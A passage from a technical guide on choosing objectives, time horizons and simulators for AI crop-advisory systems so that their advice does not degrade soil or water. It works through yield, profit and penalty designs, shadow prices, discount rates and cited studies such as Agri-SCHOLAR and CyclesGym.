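The AI cases mainly provide evidence about wrong advice, which people can usually detect within the season. Seed sown at the wrong time comes up badly, and a farmer who can't afford the recommended herbicide finds out in the shop. In the English trials, the language model once applied the rules for animal-feed wheat to a farm growing wheat for bread. The agronomist noticed, and the team reversed the change the same day. Such errors can be expensive, but the person who suffers the loss generally notices it and has a reason to complain.

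Advice can also work this season and do harm later. The Kansas nozzles did what the manufacturers promised, and in China harvests rose alongside heavy fertiliser use while the soil turned acidic. An agronomist checking such a recommendation might well approve it, because it would match what good farmers in the district were already doing. Better models will make fewer plain mistakes, but they won't remove this problem if the system is still designed to improve only the coming harvest.

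Some recommendations cause both short-term and long-term harm. If a chatbot tells a farmer to apply all the nitrogen at sowing, heavy rain can carry nitrate below the roots. The crop may then run short of nitrogen in early summer, which the farmer will see. The lost nitrate will reach a well years later, when nobody is likely to connect it with the chatbot's advice.

The lack of recorded soil damage from AI advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice is safe. In the earlier example of the farmer who sells the straw, soil sampling would not detect the carbon loss for roughly a decade, but the English trials lasted only three seasons.

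## Choose what the system should maximise

Advice aimed only at profit saved nitrogen in the English wheat trials because the usual rates were wasteful. Once a farm stops wasting fertiliser, it can make no more savings of that kind. A developer who wants the system to protect the soil beyond that point has to include soil protection in the objective.

The wheat yield curve from the previous section gives an idea of how much the objective matters. The field is the same illustrative one, and nitrogen still costs 5 kg of grain per kilogram:

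| Objective | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Yield (t/ha) | Yield minus fertiliser cost (t/ha of grain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 343 | 8.38 | 6.67 |
| Profit | 217 | 8.10 | 7.02 |
| Yield minus 10 kg of grain per kg of nitrogen | 143 | 7.56 | 6.84 |

Maximising yield takes 126 kg more nitrogen than maximising profit and produces only 0.28 tonnes more grain. Doubling the cost of nitrogen in the objective, as in the last row, cuts the nitrogen rate by 74 kg and the farmer's net return by about 2.5%. All three objectives leave out soil carbon, acidity and erosion.

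### Yield and profit

When a system maximises yield, a harm affects its advice only by reducing the coming harvest. The system will try not to waterlog or starve the crop, but neither nitrate in a well nor the cost of the fertiliser lowers its score.

Researchers still build systems that aim only to raise yield. *Agri-SAGE* (Balasubramaniam, Charan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which a language model proposes a season's plan for maize, the crop simulator APSIM runs it, and the model revises the plan to raise the grain yield. APSIM also calculates changes in soil carbon, but the model receives only the yield and two measures of crop stress. In a simulation of the drought year 2019, one version of the program chose 5,000 kg of manure per hectare and deep tillage. Manure tends to raise soil carbon and deep tillage tends to lower it, but the goal of raising yield did not require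 the program to check which effect was larger.

A system that maximises profit counts the cost of inputs, so it stops adding nitrogen when the extra grain no longer pays for it. How much this protects the environment depends on prices. *AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to manage simulated crops. Its profit objective deducts 3.5 kg of grain for each kilogram of nitrogen, but only 0.05 kg for each millimetre of irrigation, so 500 mm of irrigation costs 25 kg of grain, or 0.3% of a harvest of 8,500 kg. The system would gain almost nothing by saving water, even where groundwater levels are falling.

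Subsidies can do the same for fertiliser. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (Charan, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an advisory system that uses prices published by the Indian government, at which a kilogram of nitrogen costs about as much as 0.6 kg of maize. At that ratio, the most profitable rate on the wheat curve would be about 320 kg per hectare, not far below the 343 kg that maximises yield.

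Profit also leaves out harm to other people, and harm to the field that comes after the period it covers. Measuring profit over more years only partly helps. In one task set by Gui and colleagues, a model chooses between maize and soybeans every year for 19 years and is scored on total gross revenue. It receives soil nitrogen measurements each year, but the state of the soil affects the score only if it changes one of those 19 harvests.

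### Penalties on inputs

A simple way to discourage overuse is to make inputs more expensive in the objective than they are in the shop. Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern (2025), in *WOFOSTGym*, provide a simulator for training crop-management programs by reinforcement learning. Its default reward is based on yield, but developers can replace it, and one of the examples is

R = Yield − C(F + I)

where F is the fertiliser applied, I is the irrigation, and C sets the size of the penalty. A higher C makes the system use less of both. This usually reduces leaching, and it should also slow acidification and pumping.

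The formula uses the same penalty weight, C, for every input. In WOFOSTGym's units, a kilogram of fertiliser therefore counts as much as a centimetre of water, which is 100,000 litres per hectare. There is no reason to think these do equal harm. The formula also ignores timing, so 100 kg of nitrogen applied just before a storm receives the same penalty as 100 kg applied when the crop is growing fastest.

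More importantly, some slow harms don't come from fertiliser or water. If a farmer sells all the straw, ploughs twice and leaves the soil bare over winter, F and I stay the same. A high penalty could even reduce soil carbon, because an underfed crop leaves less residue. Crop rotation is missing too, and WOFOSTGym does not yet support planning rotations.

This kind of objective has been common for several years. In *CropGym*, Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis (2021) rewarded a program for the extra wheat that fertiliser produced, minus β kg of grain for each kilogram of fertiliser. They estimated that a β of about 1 matched the farmer's costs, and used 10 to discourage environmental damage. In *Nitrogen management with reinforcement learning and crop growth models*, Kallenberg, Overweg and colleagues (2023) estimated that a β of about 2 matched costs, and also used 10. Their trained policy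 still applied more nitrogen than a fixed schedule whose dose they had optimised for the same objective. In two dry test years the best dose was zero, but the policy fertilised anyway. A penalty on each kilogram therefore doesn't guarantee a low total.

*Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2022) penalised leaching directly. At harvest, the program earned 0.1 points per kilogram of plant weight. It lost 0.1 points for each kilogram of nitrogen applied and each kilogram of nitrate leached, and lost more if the total nitrogen applied exceeded a set limit. On a simulated Florida field, leaching was 33 kg per hectare under the trained policy and 65 kg under a standard schedule with the same amount of nitrogen.

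That is a large improvement, but the leaching penalty probably had little to do with it. Leaching 32 kg less added 3.2 points, while the heavier crop added another 164. Nearly all of the policy's advantage came from getting more of the nitrogen into the plants, which also reduced leaching. Where leaching and yield conflict, a penalty this small would hardly affect the advice. *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection* (2026), for example, still uses a reward that combines profit with a leaching term.

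Gui and colleagues offer two other, more careful objectives. The water objective subtracts 10% of a reference yield for 500 mm of irrigation. It also adds steeply rising penalties if the system uses more than 500 mm or lets the yield fall below 80% of the reference. If the reference is 8,500 kg, it deducts 850 kg of grain for those 500 mm, 34 times as much as their profit objective does. The nutrient objective penalises over-application and soil nutrient levels that end the season outside a target range. This could detect the hidden nitrogen deficit of the efficiency winner in the Nebraska contest. Neither objective includes carbon, pH or erosion.

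### A price for each harm

Instead of penalising fertiliser and water, a developer can penalise the damage they do. This takes a shadow price for each kind of damage, meaning a money value for a harm that has no market price. Agri-SCHOLAR is a recent example. It gives weekly advice on nitrogen and irrigation for maize in South Asia. Language models propose a sensible range for each action, and an optimiser tries plans within those ranges in APSIM and picks the one with the highest

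R = revenue − production costs − sustainability penalty

The production costs are fertiliser, irrigation and labour. The penalty is the sum of five harms, each multiplied by its shadow price:

| Harm | Measure | Shadow price | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterlogging | Average share of the drainable pore space that is full of water | $248.88 per hectare for a fully saturated season | Crop losses and drainage costs |
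| Excess nitrogen | Nitrogen applied beyond the crop's demand that day, averaged over the season | $99.55 per kg/ha of average excess | Chosen penalty |
| Deep drainage | Water that passes below the roots | $0.75 per mm | Chosen value for lost water and nutrients |
| Nitrogen leaching | Nitrogen that passes below the roots | $1.24 per kg | Chosen value, described as conservative |
| Loss of soil carbon | Fall in soil organic carbon from start to end | $7.47 per kg | Social cost of carbon |

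These dollars reflect local purchasing power, so they are comparable to the system's maize price of $1.04 per kilogram, not to American prices.

Charan and colleagues give a full calculation only for the carbon price. They start from an estimate that each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted does $417 of damage worldwide. A tonne of carbon makes 44/12 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the damage is about $1.53 per kilogram of carbon. They convert this to 146 units of local currency and round up to 150. About 20 of those units buy what a dollar buys in the United States, so the $1.53 becomes $7.47 when adjusted for purchasing power.

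The social cost of carbon measures damage to the climate. It does not include what the farmer loses when the soil holds less water and supplies fewer nutrients, so it is an odd basis for a price on soil fertility. It is also very uncertain, and the exact price can change which plan ranks first. At $7.47 per kg, a loss of 200 kg of carbon per hectare would cost $1,494. In simulations of an irrigated site, Agri-SCHOLAR's advice raised mean net profit by $1,066 per hectare over the package of practices, the fixed regional calendar of operations. The carbon loss would exceed that gain, but at a price 30% lower it would cost about $1,046, slightly less than the gain.

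However, the carbon term can hardly have made any difference in those simulations. The mean penalty for all five harms was $267 per hectare, which is the price of at most 36 kg of carbon. Averaging the published results for each season gives about 244 mm of drainage and 23 kg of leached nitrogen, which account for about $210 of that penalty. The remaining $57 is the price of less than 8 kg of carbon. In the earlier example, selling the straw reduced soil carbon by about 300 kg in the first year alone.

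The simulated soils may really have kept nearly all their carbon, or the carbon figure the program reads from APSIM may barely respond to what the program does. The results tables don't list carbon separately, so it's impossible to tell from them which is true. A developer who wants to reuse this objective should first simulate a plan that ought to lose a lot of carbon, and check that the penalty rises.

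The optimiser also has few ways to protect soil carbon, because it chooses only the urea and the irrigation. Keeping the straw, ploughing less or growing a different crop would usually do more, but it can't choose any of these, so even a perfect carbon price would have little effect.

Another weakness is in the way the carbon term counts change:

carbon penalty = $7.47 × max(0, carbon at the start − carbon at the end)

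A plan that adds 200 kg of carbon gets the same score on this term as one that adds nothing, so the term gives the system no incentive to rebuild soil that is poor but stable. The formula also overcharges for losses that reverse. If a field loses 100 kg one year and regains it the next, the total charge is still $747.

Counting the net change would fix both problems. *BoreaRL* (2025), a simulator for managing northern forests, includes net carbon change in its reward. Penalising only losses is still defensible, because a simulated gain may never happen, or the next farmer may reverse it by ploughing. Rewarding gains could also favour bringing in manure from other fields, which enriches one soil at the expense of another.

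Agri-SCHOLAR puts no price on some harms, including acidification, erosion, salinisation and falling groundwater. Its price on drainage may make salinisation and falling groundwater worse, because water that drains below the roots flushes out salt and can refill the aquifer. Some drainage is therefore useful on some irrigated land. Counting the total nitrogen leached also misses how concentrated the nitrate is in the drainage water. Drainage and leaching both fell by about half in the simulations, so the water that did drain away contained about as much nitrate per litre as before.

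### When the prices are wrong

Adding ecological values to an objective doesn't help if they are in the wrong order. *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (Yao, 2026) describes a program trained to rearrange land use in a 25 km square on the lake's western shore. This was simulated land planning, not farm advice, but a farm advisory system could go wrong in the same way.

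The program's reward came from a table of "ecosystem service values" in dollars per hectare per year. Yao took the ratios between land types from global averages and scaled them to a study of a wetland in Malawi. This valued trees at $238, ordinary cropland at $246 and built-up land at $295. In a test where these values were the whole reward, the program aggressively expanded built-up land. That was correct under the table's values, because replacing a hectare of trees with buildings gained $57 a year.

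Yao's main version added rewards for planting trees beside water and for keeping each land use in compact blocks. It also raised the value of cropland by 35%, assuming farmers would use regenerative methods. The program then put more trees along the shore and mostly converted land to crops, which now had the highest value of any land type it was allowed to change. The versions also differed in some training settings, so they aren't perfectly comparable, but the table alone explains the direction of both plans.

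A developer can catch some of these errors without running anything, by dividing the value per kilogram of one outcome by that of another. In Agri-SCHOLAR, a kilogram of soil carbon is worth about 7 kg of maize, while a kilogram of leached nitrogen offsets only 1.2 kg. The optimiser would therefore increase leaching by 10 kg to gain 13 kg of maize, if nothing else changed. An agronomist or a water company could judge whether that trade is sensible.

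### Penalties or limits

Instead of pricing a harm, the designer can set a limit on it, such as a maximum amount of nitrogen per hectare. The system then maximises profit among the plans that stay within that limit. *To Measure or Not* (2025), for example, trains a program to fertilise winter wheat under the Dutch legal limit on nitrogen.

If field and market conditions never changed, a penalty and a limit could give the same advice. Suppose the limit on the illustrative wheat field is 167 kg of nitrogen. At that rate, one more kilogram of nitrogen would bring the farmer a net gain worth about 3.2 kg of grain, after subtracting the nitrogen's cost. A penalty equal to 3.2 kg of grain per kilogram of nitrogen would therefore also lead the system to recommend 167 kg. Every limit that changes the advice implies a penalty like this, even if nobody has calculated it.

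The system with the penalty and the system with the limit give different recommendations when prices change. If the price of grain doubles while the penalty and the cost of fertiliser stay the same in money, the system with the penalty will recommend about 234 kg, while the one with the limit will still recommend 167 kg. The lower amount is better for the water, but keeping to it costs the farmer more than before.

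Limits are also practical, because nobody has to agree on what a kilogram of nitrate is worth and an inspector can check a fertiliser record against a number. They suit shared resources like groundwater particularly well, as the fall in pumping in Sheridan County suggests. But a system gains nothing by staying well below a limit. A single limit also suits some fields badly. Among the six English wheat fields that RB209 treated almost alike, a limit of 170 kg would be far too loose for one and very expensive for another. Yao prefers adjustable rewards to hard rules alone because planners can change the weights to suit different priorities.

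Some limits may be impossible to meet. If a field is still losing carbon that built up under prairie, every available plan might break a rule that soil carbon must never fall. The limit would then have to be a maximum rate of loss.

A developer also has to make sure that the system stays within its limits. Solow and colleagues tried to stop fertiliser runoff from simulated potato fields by subtracting 10,000 from the reward whenever it happened. The trained policy still caused some runoff, even when it had all the relevant information about rain and fertiliser. In another test, programs were trained to imitate a policy that never broke its limits on fertiliser and water, but they broke those limits on average on between 0.3 and 4.5 days per season.

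Removing forbidden actions before the system chooses is safer. Yao's program could not place new crops or buildings next to water, and this rule protected the shore even in the version that built over everything else. Another of Yao's limits would have ended a run if the amount of water that plants and soil released into the air fell too far, but it had no effect because it allowed a decrease of 100%.

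Removing actions works well for limiting a fertiliser dose, which the farmer controls. Leaching depends on the weather, so no system can guarantee that it stays below a fixed limit. A developer can still reject any plan that exceeds the limit in more than, say, one in ten simulated years.

### Letting farmers choose, and paying them

A system can offer farmers several options instead of a single answer. *AgWise*, from the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, proposes a system that would give farmers a set of feasible packages and show them the trade-offs, including short-term gains against soil restoration. It is a concept paper, so it offers no evidence about which packages farmers would choose.

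On the illustrative wheat field, the farmer might choose between 217 kg and 167 kg of nitrogen. The lower rate costs about 1% of the net return and leaves about 44 kg less surplus nitrogen in the soil. Many farmers might accept that trade-off, but a system that reports only the most profitable plan would never show it to them. The developer should first drop any plan that is worse than another in every respect, because nobody has a reason to choose it.

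Language models may make it easier to offer such choices. Gui and colleagues trained a model only on yield and had it reason before acting. The training also improved its results on profit, water and nutrient objectives when the prompt asked for them. An adviser could then change the objective by changing the prompt, without retraining the model, though so far this has worked only in simulation.

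Letting the farmer choose protects other people only weakly, because the farmer who saves 1% by using more nitrogen doesn't drink from the well downstream. For most systems, the best design probably combines limits on groundwater and total nitrogen, prices for carbon and leaching within those limits, and a short list of plans for the farmer to choose from.

Farmers may ignore advice that lowers their income. Solow and colleagues base their default reward on yield partly because they consider profitability the main reason farmers adopt a practice. A cost of 1% may not be a serious problem, because weather and prices change a farmer's income by much more than that. The lost income is a serious problem when the advice is not to sell straw. At a price that Charan and colleagues cite for maize stalks, 5 tonnes would bring in about $950. At their carbon price, the 300 kg of soil carbon lost in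 the first year is worth about $2,240. But most of the benefit of keeping that carbon in the soil goes to the rest of the world, so a poor farmer would be right to sell the straw.

Paying the farmer $950 to keep the straw would be a good bargain for everyone else. But the deal is hard to arrange, because the buyer can't easily check whether the farmer kept the straw, or tell which farmers would have kept it without payment. *Learning Principal-Agent Contracts for Equitable Smallholder Carbon Farming* (2026) deals with contracts for this situation.

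Without a payment, a developer should at least keep the farmer's money separate from the value of the harm avoided. Agri-SCHOLAR's "net profit" combines the two. Of the $1,066 gain at the irrigated site, $228 is a reduction in penalties that no farmer pays. The cash gain is about $838, and a farmer who expected the full amount might not trust the next recommendation.

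## Choose how many years to count

Agri-SCHOLAR deducts the soil carbon lost between the start and the end of one season, but it doesn't calculate how that loss affects later harvests. Balasubramaniam and colleagues also plan for only one season. An objective that covers one season leaves out the income that good soil would bring in later ones.

Three settings determine how much the future counts. The horizon is the number of seasons the objective includes. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which later income loses weight, so at 10% a payment of $110 next year counts the same as $100 now. The terminal value is the value the objective assigns to the soil at the end of the horizon.

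### Two plans for the same field

Suppose that plan A earns $1,000 per hectare in the first year but wears out the soil, so its income falls by 1% every year. Plan B looks after the soil and earns a steady $950. (The figures are invented.) Plan A earns more in each of the first six years, so a farmer who compared the two plans year by year would see no reason to doubt it until year seven. B's total overtakes A's later still, and the date depends on the discount rate:

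| Discount rate | Year in which B's total overtakes A's |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12 |
| 5% | 13 |
| 10% | 15 |
| 15% | 19 |
| 20% | Never |

At ordinary discount rates, the horizon matters more than the rate. Raising the rate from 0 to 10% delays the crossover by only three years. A system with a ten-year horizon recommends plan A even without discounting, and most advisory systems use a much shorter horizon than that.

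Over an unlimited horizon, with a discount rate r, the totals are

A = 1000(1 + r)/(r + 0.01)  and  B = 950(1 + r)/r

A is larger only if r is above 0.19, or 19%. If the damage is permanent and each year of plan A cuts what plan B can earn afterwards by 1%, choosing A for the first year brings in an extra $50 now and costs $9.50 in every later year. The farmer is in effect borrowing $50 from the soil at 19% interest, which is worse than a bank loan at 8% but better than borrowing at 30% from the only lender available.

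### What the soil is worth at the end

With a terminal value, the objective becomes

V = Σ πₜ/(1 + r)^(t−1) + S/(1 + r)^T, summed over years t = 1 to T

where πₜ is the profit in year t, T is the horizon and S is the value of the soil when the horizon ends. Without S, the system has no reason to leave the soil in good condition, and towards the end it has less and less reason to spend anything on it.

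A tenant with a five-year lease is in the same position. Over five years, plan A earns $4,901 per hectare and plan B earns $4,750. At a 10% discount rate, A's advantage is worth $134 per hectare today. A tenant who won't be paid for the condition of the soil at the end of the lease is better off with A. B becomes the better choice only if the tenant receives at least $215 per hectare at that point for leaving the soil undamaged.

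The landlord should be willing to pay that. After five years of plan A, the soil can earn 4.9% less. If the next farmer follows plan B and the damage is permanent, the loss is about $47 a year, which is worth $512 at the end of the lease. A lease that made the tenant pay even half of that $512 would change the choice of plan.

But entering the $512 in the software without changing the lease would be a mistake. The system would recommend plan B, and the tenant would lose $151 over five years to benefit somebody else. It would be better to show the tenant both plans and show the landlord the $512.

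A good terminal value can also make up for a short horizon. At a 10% rate, losing $9.50 a year forever is equivalent to losing $95 today. A system that counted only one season, but deducted $95 for each percent of earning power the soil lost, would choose plan B immediately. This deduction is a shadow price on the soil's final condition, and it shortens the calculation, but somebody still has to estimate how much the damage will cost in later years.

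### Do owners and tenants treat soil differently?

An owner should care about the soil even in the last year before selling if buyers pay more for good soil. Saliba's *Soil Productivity and Farmers' Erosion Control Incentives* cites a survey in which 80% of farmers agreed that consistent erosion control raises a farm's sale price, but the strength of this belief did not predict which farmers practised erosion control. The paper also describes a detailed 1984 study of farm sales by Gardner, which found no discernible effect of conservation practices on land prices. If that is still true, an owner close to retirement has much the same incentives as the tenant.

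In a 2000 study of 941 American maize growers, Meredith Soule and colleagues found that tenants were less likely than owners to use practices that are slow to bring benefits, such as grassed waterways and contour farming. Tenants who paid a cash rent were also less likely than owners to use conservation tillage, which can bring benefits sooner, but tenants who shared the crop with the landlord were not. In 2008, Hanan Jacoby and Ghazala Mansuri found that farmers in Pakistan invested less in plots they leased than in plots they owned. They compared plots farmed by the same household, so differences between farmers can't explain the result. Farmers also invested more in leased plots when their tenancy was more secure.

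An advisory system should therefore ask who owns the field and how long the farmer expects to farm it. A tenant and an owner with identical soil may need different advice. A system that assumes every farmer will stay indefinitely will give tenants recommendations they have good reason to ignore.

### When running the soil down is rational

McConnell (1983), in *An Economic Model of Soil Conservation*, asked when a farmer's preferred rate of erosion differs from the best rate for society. Coxhead (1995), in *Economic Modeling of Land Degradation in Developing Countries*, sets out the model. With the sale value of the farm included, the farmer maximises

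∫ e^(−rt) [p·h(t)·G(s, x, z) − c·z] dt + e^(−rT)·R(x at time T), from t = 0 to T

subject to dx/dt = k − s

Here x is the depth of the soil, s is the soil lost each year, and k is the soil that forms naturally. Bought inputs such as fertiliser are z, and they cost c per unit. G is output, which sells at price p, h(t) is technical progress, and R is the sale value of the land. In this model, output rises with soil loss because farming that erodes the soil brings in more this year than careful farming.

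The solution treats soil like any other asset. The farmer accepts soil loss until the extra income from losing one more unit equals the value of keeping it. If conditions are steady and the horizon is long, the value of a unit is the yearly income it produces divided by the discount rate. Suppose a millimetre of topsoil adds $2 a year to income. It is worth $40 at a 5% rate and $10 at 20%. If saving it costs $25, the farmer should save it at the 5% rate but not at 20%. With a short horizon, the value also depends on how much the millimetre adds to the farm's sale price. If it adds nothing, the soil has no value to the seller on the last day.

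It can therefore make sense to lose soil faster than it forms, even for society as a whole. Coxhead says this is more likely if fertiliser can substitute for soil depth, or if better technology keeps income rising while the soil gets thinner. Conservation can also cost too much. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Soil Conservation Market Failure and Program Performance* (1983) cites a government study in Iowa that put the cost of conservation techniques at three times the benefit to farmers.

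McConnell concluded that private and social rates of erosion are the same under most institutional arrangements, so public policy should aim to reduce erosion only where it causes significant pollution. This is a useful warning against assuming that every farmer who loses soil is making a mistake. But the conclusion holds only if land and credit markets work well, and Gardner's land prices are a reason to doubt that land markets do. Coxhead adds that farmers who can't borrow at normal rates will discount the future too heavily.

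The model also assumes that damage is gradual. On some tropical hillsides, crops root in only a few centimetres of soil, and farmers abandon the land when that soil is gone. Coxhead describes a Philippine study of building terraces to hold the soil, in which the ratio of benefits to costs was several times higher once the calculation allowed for the soil running out. An objective that assumes a smooth 1% decline would seriously undervalue soil there.

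Farmers' actual discount rates are hard to measure. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) infers them from satellite maps of maize and soybeans in Story County, Iowa, from 2010 to 2023. Planting maize after maize brings in money now but uses up fertility, while soybeans leave nitrogen for the next crop. Owners rotated only some of the time on a third of the fields, and their choices there implied a discount rate between 18 and 47% a year. Almost all rates in that range would favour plan A.

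That estimate is fragile. The evidence that these owners looked ahead at all is that they replanted maize slightly less often as it became more profitable (41.6% of the time, down from 43.1%). Without one statistical smoothing step, the range becomes 59 to 118%. About half of the county's fields were almost always rotated, and the main method gave no usable estimate for them. A developer should ask farmers about their debts and plans rather than copy a rate from this study.

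### What CyclesGym found about planning ahead

Early crop environments for reinforcement learning covered one season. *Learning Long-Term Crop Management Strategies with CyclesGym* (Turchetta, Corinzia and colleagues, 2022) introduced one that runs for many years, built on Cycles, a crop simulator that carries soil water, carbon and nitrogen over from year to year. The researchers trained policies on two tasks, using soil and weather data from Pennsylvania.

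In the nitrogen task, the program chooses a dose for maize every week, from 0 to 150 kg per hectare, for one, two or five years. Its reward is the value of the harvest minus the cost of the nitrogen. Developers can add limits on leaching, gas losses and total fertiliser, but these experiments rewarded profit alone. The average profits, in dollars per hectare per year, were:

| Policy | Tested for one year | Tested for five years |
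|---|---|---|
| Trained for as long as the test | 2,050 | 2,030 |
| Trained for one year only | 2,050 | 1,740 |
| Trained for as long as the test, but without seeing crop, soil or weather | 2,040 | 1,990 |
| Schedule based on Pennsylvania advice | 1,860 | 1,570 |
| No nitrogen | 740 | 380 |

The policy trained for one year looks perfect in a one-year test, but over five years it earns 14% less than the policy trained for five. The last row suggests why. The simulated soil starts with some nitrogen, which crops use up, so the same practice earns less in later years. A policy trained for one year can learn to rely on that nitrogen because its training ends before the nitrogen runs low. The five-year test also includes soil conditions that were absent from its training, and the experiment doesn't show how much each problem contributes to the 14% gap.

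Training for the right number of years mattered much more than reacting to conditions. Information about the crop, soil and weather raised five-year profit by only 2%. When Turchetta and colleagues added a fixed cost for each fertiliser application in a one-year version of the task, the policy without this information usually did as well as the policy with it, or better.

The five-year policies often used substantially more nitrogen than the standard schedules, because the reward did not penalize the environmental harm from leaching. The objective also placed no value on the soil's condition after the fifth year, and the program was given the number of years left. It therefore had an incentive to leave the soil short of nitrogen at the end. A buyer could check for this by running the simulation for a few more years under ordinary management and comparing the harvests.

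In the rotation task, the program chooses between maize and soybeans each spring for nearly two decades, and picks the planting week. It applies no fertiliser, so maize depends on the nitrogen that soybeans leave behind. A version given only the list of crops it had already planted did slightly better than one given measurements of soil nitrogen, earning $1,310 per hectare a year against $1,290 in later years at the same site. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that the crop history contained information about decaying soybean residue that the nitrogen measurements missed.

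That is a good reason to give an advisory system a field's history, which most farmers know and costs nothing to measure. But over a longer period at a second site, the two learned policies averaged $1,130 and $1,120, less than the $1,190 earned by a fixed rotation of two years of soybeans and one of maize. All these results come from a simulator, and Turchetta and colleagues warn against assuming that they would hold on a real farm.

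### Why slow effects are hard to learn

Reinforcement learning has to work out which past actions caused a reward, and this is harder when the reward arrives years later because weather and hundreds of other decisions have affected it too. Suppose weather typically moves yearly income under the two plans up or down by $200. A program that tries plan A for one year before switching to B gains $50 in the first year and loses about $130 over 20 years. The loss is larger than the gain, but random weather typically moves the 20-year total by about $890. The program therefore needs roughly 130 one-year runs of each option to detect the gain, but about 375 runs of 20 years to detect the loss, or nearly 60 times as many simulated years. Running both options through the same weather would remove much of this noise, but standard training methods don't do this by default.

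Slow benefits cause a similar problem. *Learning Principal-Agent Contracts for Equitable Smallholder Carbon Farming* simulates farmers who can adopt practices that build soil carbon. In the simulation, any yield loss is immediate, while gains take three seasons to reach full size. The practices also cost more at first, while farmers learn them. A program that drops such a practice after one season will mostly record the yield loss and the higher initial costs.

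Recent work confirms this difficulty in practice. Solow and colleagues trained programs to manage jujube, a fruit tree, over three seasons, but none matched a simple schedule that alternated nitrogen and water. On a single season of wheat, the same methods easily beat a similar schedule. In the carbon-farming simulation, the training method that CyclesGym used failed to find a competitive policy, although a different method did. Gui and colleagues got good results with language models on their 19-year task, but only for gross revenue.

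Developers can also set a very high discount rate without meaning to. Many training programs multiply later rewards by a fixed factor at each step, often 0.99 by default. CyclesGym used the default settings of a standard software library, which include this factor. In its rotation task, each step is a year, so 0.99 amounts to a discount rate of about 1% a year. In its nitrogen task, each step is a week, so a reward one year later is multiplied by 0.99^52, or about 0.59. That is a discount rate of 69% a year, at which a loss ten years away would count for about half a percent of its real size.

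This didn't stop the five-year policies from learning to manage nitrogen, because a shortage shows up in the next harvest or two, but it would make a slow loss of carbon almost invisible. A developer who wants a discount rate of 5% a year needs a weekly discount factor of about 0.9991. Anyone judging a trained policy should ask for the factor and the length of a step, because both are needed to calculate the discount rate the program actually used.

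### How far ahead to plan

A disadvantage of long horizons is that small errors in a simulator add up over decades. A small error in the rate of decline can reverse the advice. If plan A's income is simulated to fall by 1% a year but actually falls by 0.5%, plan B takes 22 years rather than 12 to overtake it without discounting, and never does at a 10% discount rate. A trial lasting a few seasons would be too short to distinguish the two rates.

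Prices and the climate will change too, so a plan that is best over 30 years at today's prices may prove a poor choice within ten. This uncertainty doesn't favour plan A, because a farmer who keeps the soil in good condition can switch to A later if prices make it worthwhile, but may not be able to switch back for decades once the soil is run down.

The most serious objection is that poor farmers need income now. Ciriacy-Wantrup (1951), in *Dollars and Sense in Conservation*, pointed out that a farmer may deplete a farm because he can't afford to conserve it. Plan B would be bad advice for a family that needs $980 per hectare this year, however good it looks over 20 years, because the family couldn't live on it.

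A system can avoid relying on long forecasts by planning a few years at a time. It might plan five years, recommend only the first year's actions, measure the soil, and then plan again. To keep it from ignoring everything after year five, the developer can set a minimum soil condition. If the soil must keep at least 97% of its original earning power, for example, the system can recommend Plan A for three years before the farmer has to switch to B. The family gets the higher income when it needs it most, and the soil loses no more than 3% of its earning power.

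The developer must set the floor relative to the first soil measurement. If each new plan only has to keep 97% of the level at its own start, the system can recommend A this year, schedule a switch for later, and do the same next year. Every plan would meet the rule, but the soil would still decline by 1% a year indefinitely. The floor also has to allow for measurement error, because soil carbon samples can easily vary by more than 3%. For carbon, limiting practices known to reduce it may work better than setting a floor on the measured stock.

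*Robust Crop Planning under Uncertainty* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses limits on practices over a seven-year horizon. Its program assigns crops to 54 plots in a North China village. It maximises total profit under the worst plausible forecast of yields, prices and costs, subject to a minimum number of seasons between plantings of the same crop on a plot. This rule doesn't require an accurate forecast of the soil. The resulting plans contained more legumes than plans made from a single forecast. The program doesn't model soil carbon or acidity, and its objective has no terminal value, so the claim that these rotations restore fertility depends on what agronomists already know about legumes.

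Payments can make up the lost income more directly. Plan A earns $152 more than plan B over the first six years, $50 of it in the first year. A grant of $152, or a cheap loan, would let the farmer choose B from the start without being worse off in any year. But such payments may not reach the farmers who need them. In the carbon-farming simulation, a company trained to maximise its own profit achieved 87.7% of the possible adoption on large farms and only 8.2% on small ones. Measuring carbon cost more per hectare on small farms, and the company had to offer every farm the same contract. The gap disappeared when measurement cost the same per hectare on every farm.

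## Check what the crop simulator can and cannot represent

A long horizon protects the soil only if the simulator carries damage from one season into the next. Many developers reset the simulated soil every season, and every simulator leaves out some kinds of damage. The optimiser can't account for damage missing from the simulation, however well the developer has chosen the objective and the discount rate. Trained policies depend especially heavily on simulators. In 2023 Kallenberg and colleagues noted that practically all the earlier farm studies they listed had trained their policies in simulation.

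### How a simulator computes a season

The user first supplies a weather record, a description of each soil layer, the traits of the crop variety and a management plan. The simulator then works through the season one day at a time. With invented numbers, a day in June might go like this:

1. The simulator reads the day's temperature, sunlight and rain. If maize develops only above 8°C, a day that averages 22°C adds 14 degree-days. The crop flowers when its total reaches a figure set for the variety.
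2. It updates the water in each soil layer. Suppose the top layer holds 90 mm and can keep at most 100 mm from draining. Rain adds 30 mm, 5 mm runs off, and evaporation and roots take 4 mm. That leaves 111 mm, so 11 mm drains to the layer below.
3. It updates the nitrogen. Microbes release some from organic matter, fertiliser adds more, and nitrate moves with the draining water. If the layer's 111 mm of water contains 40 kg of nitrate nitrogen per hectare, the 11 mm that drains takes about 4 kg with it.
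4. It calculates growth from the sunlight that the leaves intercept, and then reduces it for any shortage. In many simulators the scarcest resource sets the limit. If the crop could have grown by 200 kg per hectare but has only 90% of the water and 70% of the nitrogen it needs, it grows by 140 kg. Part of that growth becomes new leaves, which intercept more light the next day.
5. After perhaps 150 such days the crop matures, and the simulator reports the yield. The roots and any straw left on the field join the soil's organic matter, which decays roughly as in the carbon balance equation.

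The simulator usually treats everything else about the soil as fixed. Soil depth, density and pH may affect the simulated crop, but ploughing and fertiliser don't change them in the simulation. So even if a brochure lists soil pH among a system's inputs, the system may not be able to predict acidification.

### Which slow harms the simulators include

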